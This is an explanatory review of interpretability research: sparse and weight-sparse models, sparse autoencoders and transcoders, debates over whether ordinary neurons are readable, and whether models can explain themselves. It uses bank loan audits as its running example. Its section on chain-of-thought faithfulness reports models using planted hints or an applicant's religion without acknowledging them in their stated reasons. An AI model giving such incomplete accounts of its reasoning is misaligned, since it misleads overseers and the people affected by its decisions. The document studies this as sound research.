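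That goal is still distant. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained a model with about 100 million nonzero weights, but that was a quarter of its weights, and its only task was to predict steps in short artificial proofs. Weight-sparse transformers aren't yet an option for a bank that needs a model to read letters.

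### Limiting active neurons instead

An alternative that takes less compute is to keep all the connections but let only a few neurons be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active for any token. They tested the neurons by having GPT-4o-mini describe what activated each one and then use the description to predict whether it would be active on new text.

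The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% of the time for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would score 50%. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide to match that dense model's loss. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from limiting the active neurons rather than from the extra width.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This suggests that squeezing features into fewer neurons can cause superposition, but it does not suggest that superposition explains every unreadable neuron in a large model.

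Developers can also make an existing model sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to reduce the number of tokens that attend to one another, so developers don't have to train a new model from scratch.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models might help to explain the most capable systems even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with a set of bridges to an existing dense model. Each bridge converts between the two models' hidden states at one point. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's output in hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

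The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a node that represented the type of quotation mark and changed its value from "double" to "single". They then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, worked less well.

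These results are preliminary. They cover two nodes that the researchers chose by hand. They show that the dense model has something corresponding to each node, but they don't show that it computes its answer by the same steps as the sparse model.

Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from dense and sparse models trained on the same artificial proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the dense model and a model with 75% of its weights set to zero was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was more clearly above chance. In one example they examined closely, the two models followed the same broad sequence of steps but used different components. An engineer might therefore be able to use a sparse model to understand how a dense model solves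 a problem, but not to find which parts of the dense model to repair.

### Adding sparse connections after training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each of the ordinary model's own weight matrices as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. This factorization creates a set of new units between $A$ and $B$, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can then look for circuits among these units.

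Yan and colleagues did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, keeping about 27 million nonzero weights, and then fine-tuned those weights. They also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, and the one trained from scratch had a loss of 3.45. Conversion used 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

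On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, switching off the circuits in the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance, or even improved it, whereas the converted model's circuits were necessary for its performance.

This directly challenges purpose-built sparse models, but it doesn't fully test OpenAI's design. Only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues turned off the limit on activations. The converted model also only approximates GPT-2, so its circuits explain GPT-2 only as far as the two models work alike.

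## How well can an ordinary language model be explained after training?

Yan and colleagues made GPT-2 easier to trace by replacing its weights with sparse ones. Most post-hoc tools leave the weights unchanged and look for readable units in the model's activations. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes two responses to superposition. Some researchers extract the overlapping features from finished models, and others design architectures that discourage the overlap.

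Both groups assume that people can't read an ordinary model's neurons directly, but several researchers challenged this in 2026. If they are right, some purpose-built designs solve a problem that ordinary models barely have.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, wanted to get around polysemanticity, the tendency of neurons to respond in several unrelated contexts. Researchers build a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in five steps:

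1. They run the model on a large body of text and record its hidden state $h$ at one layer.
2. An encoder gives each feature in a large dictionary a score, $f = \text{ReLU}(W(h - b) + c)$. The ReLU function sets negative scores to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining features, $\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a fixed vector for feature $i$.
4. Training adjusts both parts to minimize $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes active features. Some versions keep a fixed number of the highest scores instead of using the second term.
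5. People or a language model name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

In an invented example, an SAE might approximate the model's state at one word of a loan application as 3.0 times a "mortgage" vector plus 1.2 times a "formal letter" vector. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original state and this sum.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to imitate an MLP. It takes the state that enters the MLP and approximates what the MLP adds, again using only a few features. It therefore describes a step between two points in the model, whereas an SAE describes the state at one point. This helps with tracing causes, because a feature helps to activate a later one if its output vector matches the later feature's input weights. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also write directly to all later layers.

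In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model answers a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found features for Texas, an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer and that a written explanation might leave out.

### What these tools miss

Reconstruction error can be large even when the usual score, loss recovered, looks good. This score compares the model's loss with an SAE inserted to its loss with the whole hidden state set to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 10.0 with the state zeroed, and 2.4 with the SAE. The SAE has recovered $(10.0 - 2.4)/(10.0 - 2.0) = 95\%$ of the loss. But the rise of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token a probability about a third lower than before.

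Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit can require SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is difficult to convert the performance loss into compute, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

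Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with an imitation applies to transcoders. A circuit made of transcoder features describes the imitation, and it explains the original model only where the two agree. Researchers can add the reconstruction error as an extra node to make the totals match, but nobody knows what that node means.

The features are also hard to trust. SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features, which is one of the arguments for purpose-built models. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a "mortgage" feature might replace a "debt" feature whenever the text mentions mortgages. An auditor who checked only the "debt" feature would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the applicant's largest debt.

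*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) raises a more basic doubt. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard statistical analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper points to similar results in AI, where SAEs, probes, attributions and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything to explain.

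Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that random baselines match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on some tests. A high score on such a test can't show that an SAE has found the units a model uses. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

### Two changes that made neurons competitive

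Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. These circuits avoid the problem of imitation because they consist of the model's own neurons. They were also about as small and faithful as circuits made from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, but two changes in method removed that advantage.

The first change was where to measure. In Llama, neuron $j$ reads the hidden state $h$ twice and multiplies the results:

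$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h), \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the first factor works like a gate. The neuron then multiplies its fixed vector $w_j$ by its activation $a_j$ and adds the result to the hidden state. Each entry of the MLP's output mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Measuring $a_j$ instead of these entries made the circuits 100 times smaller.

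Arora and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons. No such function acts separately on the entries of the output, so a feature can just as easily spread across many of them.

The second change was the method for choosing neurons. Earlier work used integrated gradients, which are slow to calculate and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the network as linear for a given input. It calculates the nonlinear factors once and holds them fixed while it traces each neuron's influence.

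For the function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$ at $x = 2$, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, so input × gradient gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP holds $\sigma$ fixed at 0.88, so the gradient is 0.88 and the product is exactly 1.76. For a neuron that multiplies two factors, RelP also halves the gradient, because otherwise input × gradient would attribute the whole product to each factor. B-cos models use a similar idea, but RelP applies it to an ordinary model.

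RelP needed one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients in the study needed ten. RelP's approximation affects only which neurons it selects, because the researchers measured faithfulness on the original model. The results held when they chose neurons without paired sentences, and further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

A short list of neurons is still just part of an explanation. When the researchers also traced the connections among 1,000 candidate neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

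### Finding Texas without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of transcoder features. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons, each with an automatically written description. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The groups matched those in the Anthropic study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

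The researchers tested each group's role by multiplying its activations by a chosen number. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

These edits are good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. The neuron labels are less convincing, because the researchers chose 23 neurons by hand and left 234 out of their explanation. One of the two neurons labeled "Dallas" responds mainly to Houston, and one of those labeled "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

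### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata helped establish the idea that neurons are hard to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay he wrote at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, he argues that he and much of the field had misinterpreted the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His most important result for choosing a model comes from image recognition. In InceptionV1, the network that early researchers studied most, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He then retrained it with ordinary improvements that others had introduced to help deep networks learn. The model size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

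Better tools for viewing neurons can't explain the whole change, because Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still messy. The experiment is therefore close to a matched comparison, and nobody designed the better network to be readable. The experiment's main weakness is that it relies on human judgments of what is "easily interpretable". Ratings by people who didn't know which network a neuron came from would be stronger evidence.

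Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks represented broader categories. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should instead have had the most neurons that mix unrelated things.

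Cammarata also reinterprets the classic examples. Early researchers described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Superposition is not the only possible reason a neuron responds to several concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an alternative in which features don't overlap but don't line up with single neurons either. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts in perpendicular directions. The first concept activates both neurons with the same sign, and the second activates them with opposite signs. Each neuron responds to both concepts, so single neurons would be the wrong units to read,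 even though the concepts don't interfere with each other.

This may have happened in AlexNet, another early image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that older architectures are harder to read, but it also shows that we can't assume a network's neurons will be readable.

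### What the audit of Qwen found

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or negative activation, so he counts its two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. He found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, and in models with and without a mixture-of-experts design.

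Two studies from 2023 had reported far worse results. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The figures aren't comparable because the models, tools and thresholds differ. Cammarata also warns against relying on a single score.

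The 90% depends especially on what counts as one job. Cammarata says most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on new jobs during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". You can see how these jobs are related if you know the history. But someone who saw only the finished neuron might not guess the connection, and people easily invent connections between things they see together.

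An auditor may also need to distinguish a neuron's functions when they are related. For example, a neuron might begin by detecting appeals for charity and later respond to both poverty and religious organizations. Its history might explain why it responds to both, but a loan applicant would want to know which of the two had counted against her. A concept bottleneck that leaks has the same problem.

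### Can descriptions predict what neurons do?

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced the essay's informal judgments with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from strong activations.

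They then traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and three tests checked the descriptions:

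- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair.
- The agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

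The first test is fairly easy because a random passage will rarely be about Colorado. A harder version would use passages about neighbouring states. The second test is more impressive because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron responds to each token and also checks the effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, so the description might not cover a weak activation in a rejected loan application.

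### Why larger models still need more neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the first of Goodfire's results holds more widely. Using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, the researchers measured how many of the strongest neurons each model has to keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still increased.

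| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers need not conflict with circuits of 200 neurons, because the tests had different goals and methods. Arora and colleagues wanted to preserve one preference, such as "are" over "is", in simple sentences, and they fixed the other neurons at their average values. inneratom-ai wanted to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of text, and set the other neurons to zero. Much of what 286,000 neurons do for a token may be unrelated to the particular choice someone wants explained.

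The result doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% figure either, because a model can have many individually readable neurons without being readable as a whole. But it suggests that readable neurons won't automatically make larger models readable. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's claim separately.

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also depends on how it counted. Its test excluded the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends them only certain kinds of token. Grouping the tokens by a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

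In the table, OLMo's 7-billion-weight model needed 105,000 neurons per token, while Granite's 8-billion-weight model, which is nearly the same size, needed 170,000. Part of this difference may reflect how many neurons each model has. Together with Cammarata's image experiment and Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons inside experts are easier to read, the difference suggests that general-purpose models vary in how explainable they are. A bank that doesn't use a purpose-built model could therefore still consider readability when choosing a general-purpose one.

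Nobody has yet shown the effect of architecture in language models as clearly as Cammarata did for images. Arora and colleagues suggest that two recent trends, gated neurons and mixtures of experts, may have made MLPs sparser.

### Reading neurons by their outputs

Most descriptions of a neuron are based on the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look instead at what each neuron adds to the hidden state.

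One neuron in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about password cracking and in text about the Bible. It makes the word "John" more likely in both, referring to the program John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. The neuron's automatically generated description doesn't mention "John".

To interpret a neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages many gradients to read out the concepts represented at an intermediate layer. They use it to answer three objections to studying neurons:

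- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- Layers may represent the same concept differently. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- Facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

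The first answer covers only what a neuron adds in one case, so the same neuron could add different concepts on other occasions. Even when a neuron's output is consistent, its cause may be unclear. If a neuron makes "reject" more likely after both a missed payment and a mention of religion, an auditor can easily read its output but also needs to know which input activated it.

The answers also depend on the lens, a post-hoc tool with its own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the lens's average. Their improved version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

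### Neurons that work in groups

If several neurons share a task, interpreting them one at a time may miss it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

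Each community had to pass causal tests on new prompts. Removing the community, or nearly all the neurons in the same layers, had to change the model's next-token probabilities substantially. Removing only the neurons outside the community from those layers had to leave the probabilities almost unchanged. In every test, the researchers kept a few neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

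One community of six neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the community caused a median divergence of 4.99 from the original probabilities, where 0 means no change. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, these six and four of the frequently influential ones, gave a divergence of 0.053.

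The neurons in this community partly duplicate each other. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, even the one that could perform most of the community's function alone. A researcher who switched off only one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron caused a large change.

Other communities choose between "is" and "are", close brackets, or multiply numbers. In total, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. For 3.3% of prompts, a single community explained at least twelve of the model's 32 layers.

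Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify what the communities do. The table shows the share of the covered prompts for each type of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% |
| Making particular tokens less likely | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 15.3% |
| Completing words | 6.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% |
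| Other | 2.5% |

Most of these behaviours are simpler than assessing a borrower, which would presumably depend more on topics, retrieval and computation. The low coverage doesn't prove that such behaviours lack small groups of neurons. The method may have missed some groups because it analysed only the last token of each prompt and assigned each neuron to one community at a time, though several computations may share a neuron. But an auditor can't use any such groups until someone finds them.

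### Why sceptics aren't convinced

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that other researchers strongly criticized Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

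Potts's first complaint was a fair criticism of an essay presented as a working hypothesis, but it applies less to the November papers, which tested neurons by switching them off and predicting their activations. His second complaint is harder to answer, because even when neurons are readable, researchers still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some people have taken his claims too far.

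Hilton's percentage is hard to check because it depends on how you measure understanding, but the coverage figures from Shilov and colleagues support his general point. Even in a model much smaller than the best ones, their communities explained part of the computation on only about one prompt in ten.

Nanda's reaction fits the approach his team had already adopted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now try to solve practical safety problems directly and measure progress with experiments. By that standard, readable neurons matter only if they help people do something they couldn't do as well before.

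Early results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to help choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons therefore seem most useful when nobody has labelled examples of the problem, such as when a bank doesn't know which hidden influences to look for.

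### What the dispute means for purpose-built models

If the Goodfire and Anthropic researchers are right, one of the main arguments for purpose-built models is wrong. Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing in standard training pushes a network to develop readable units, but applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately could do so unintentionally. It would then be hard to justify using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on a weight-sparse model just for readable neurons, though smaller circuits might still justify the extra compute for research.

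Several comparisons that favour purpose-built designs would also need repeating with an ordinary model's own neurons as the baseline. The MONET and MoE-X papers used SAEs as the post-hoc baseline, but neurons might be a stronger one because they involve no reconstruction error and don't depend on the random initialisation of a second network.

Concept-based models would still have one advantage. Their developers choose the concept names before training, so an auditor can look up "religious affiliation" without first searching hundreds of thousands of neurons for it. The names help only to the extent that they match what the concepts represent, which researchers have to test just as they test descriptions of neurons.

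If the sceptics are right that descriptions of neurons miss too much, people who want to explain ordinary models will have to rely more on tools such as SAEs, despite their weaknesses. That would strengthen the case for building readable parts into a model. But some purpose-built models would share those weaknesses. Steerling-8B learns its unknown concepts in much the same way as an SAE learns its features, so they could also vary from one training run to another.

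Both sides could be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models at or near full capacity compress features in the hidden state but not in their neurons. She argues that the hidden state needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, designs that mainly make neurons more readable, such as MoE-X, would add little, but concept modules such as Guide Labs' would still address a real problem because they divide up the hidden state.

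## Can a model be trained to explain itself in words?

People need specialist tools, and usually access to the model's weights, to read neurons, features and circuits. Asking a model why it rejected an application is much easier, and a bank can do it with a general-purpose model that it uses through a commercial service. Researchers disagree about whether the model's answer counts as an explanation, and several groups have started training models to explain themselves better.

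### Is the answer an explanation at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it isn't:

1. A model produces an output, such as "reject".
2. When someone asks why, the model runs again and produces a second text, one token at a time, just as it produced the first.
3. A real explanation of the first run would draw on facts about that run, such as the activations, weights or training data involved.
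4. If the model can't access those facts while it writes the second text, the text can't reflect them.

Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. He gives the example of the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT answered that the case was real and appeared in legal databases, but it didn't exist.

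The weak point of the argument is the "if" in its fourth step. Attention carries forward information from earlier tokens, including hidden states the model computed while it processed the application and produced "reject". A model that explains itself in the same conversation therefore has access to some of those activations, but experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them.

Another reply is that an explanation that doesn't describe the mechanism can still be useful if it helps readers predict the model's other decisions, as the explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did. If a model cites a high debt ratio when it rejects someone and then consistently rejects others with high debt ratios, the reason is informative even if nobody knows how the model computed its decisions. Sarkar himself points out that people rarely mention neurons when they explain their actions.

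### How often stated reasons leave out what mattered

To test whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers often add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They run the model with and without the cue. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

Most of the explanations models write don't reveal the cues that influenced their answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on problems about whether one sentence follows from another. A second model that read the reasoning detected only 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer.

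Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Removing the hint changed the answer in about two-thirds of the test cases, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

Planted cues are artificial, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that newer models are swayed by them less often, which leaves these tests with less to measure. But Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar omission without planting any cues. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion when religion had changed its loan decision.

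### Do more capable models explain themselves better?

Very small models explain themselves worst, but beyond a modest size the trend is unclear. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family by how often their explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were highly misleading, meaning that they misled all five model readers.

| Family | Smaller model | Highly misleading | Larger model | Highly misleading |
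|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 15.1% | 32B | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12.9% | 27B | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 8.4% | GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 8.8% | Opus | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 5.8% | Pro | 7.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the cheaper Flash, and the difference between the two GPT-5 models could be due to chance. Longer reasoning brought little improvement. Hase and Potts found the same with gpt-oss-120b. They also found that cues were no easier to detect in the reasoning of a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model than in that of a 4-billion-weight one. *Lie to Me* (2026), which evaluates open models with 7 to 685 billion weights, cites earlier evidence that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer.

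The type of question matters more than the size of the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations removed 43% of readers' errors on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. This is mildly reassuring for a bank, although the models were predicting income, not deciding whether to lend.

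### Training a model to answer questions about its computations

Li and colleagues fine-tuned explainer models to answer three kinds of question about a subject model whose weights stayed fixed:

- **What does this feature respond to?** The explainer receives a vector from the subject's hidden state and describes the text that activates it, for example "city names". The correct answers are existing labels for sparse autoencoder features.
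- **What would happen if we replaced part of the hidden state?** The researchers take the activation for "Rome" in "Rome is the capital of" and insert it in place of the one for "Paris" in a matching sentence. The explainer predicts whether the output changes from "France", and to what. The correct answer comes from running the experiment.
- **What would happen without this part of the input?** The explainer predicts how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when the hint disappears. The correct answer again comes from running the subject model.

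If $T(M, q)$ is the answer that the tool or experiment gives to question $q$ about subject model $M$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_E\big(T(M, q) \mid q\big)\big],$$

where $p_E$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. The explainer therefore learns to predict what a post-hoc tool would report.

For the second and third kinds of question, the next table shows how often the explainer correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

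| Experiment | Subject model | Trained copy of the subject | Other model, trained | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing hidden states | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removing the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The "other model" is Llama when Qwen is being explained, and vice versa. Each model explains itself better than the other model does, so the result can't simply mean that one of them is better at explaining. Training also made a very large difference, so a buyer shouldn't judge what a model could explain by asking it before it has been trained to explain itself.

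The labels limit how good the feature descriptions can be. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest score, they attributed about 44% to poor reference labels and only about 27% to the explainer's own mistakes. One label described a feature as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", which the trained explainer correctly described as comparisons and contrasts.

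### Why a copy beat a larger model

The most important result for choosing an explainer is that the copy describes features better than Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares the copy with the other explainers and two baselines. A judge model scored the descriptions of features that the researchers had left out of training. The score for whole hidden states is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activations predicted from a description and the actual ones. The last column shows how similar the explainer's hidden states are to the subject's on the same text.

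| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole hidden states | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | Same model |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adapter trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | |

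Li and colleagues attribute the ranking to similarity between the models' hidden states. The closer an explainer's hidden states are to the subject's, the better it can put the subject's into words. They call this privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way that other models can't.

The scores fit that account, but they also show that the subject isn't the only model with the advantage. Llama 3 8B, an earlier release with the same architecture, did just as well. The two models may share little more than a coordinate system. Two networks can store the same information in different directions, and this measure would then put their similarity near zero. A model that uses different directions from the subject would first have to learn a translation. On whole hidden states, both Qwen and the 70B model did worse than a simple lookup of the nearest label, which suggests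 that their translations failed on unfamiliar vectors.

Those two models were also at a disadvantage in the comparison. Qwen's adapter started from random values, without the advance training that had helped the 70B model. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model only with LoRA, a method that uses less compute by adjusting a small set of added weights. This second disadvantage probably matters less, since Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same with LoRA as with full training.

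Skill at following instructions can apparently matter more than similarity to the subject model. When Gemma 2 9B was the subject, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on new features, while an exact copy scored only 43.

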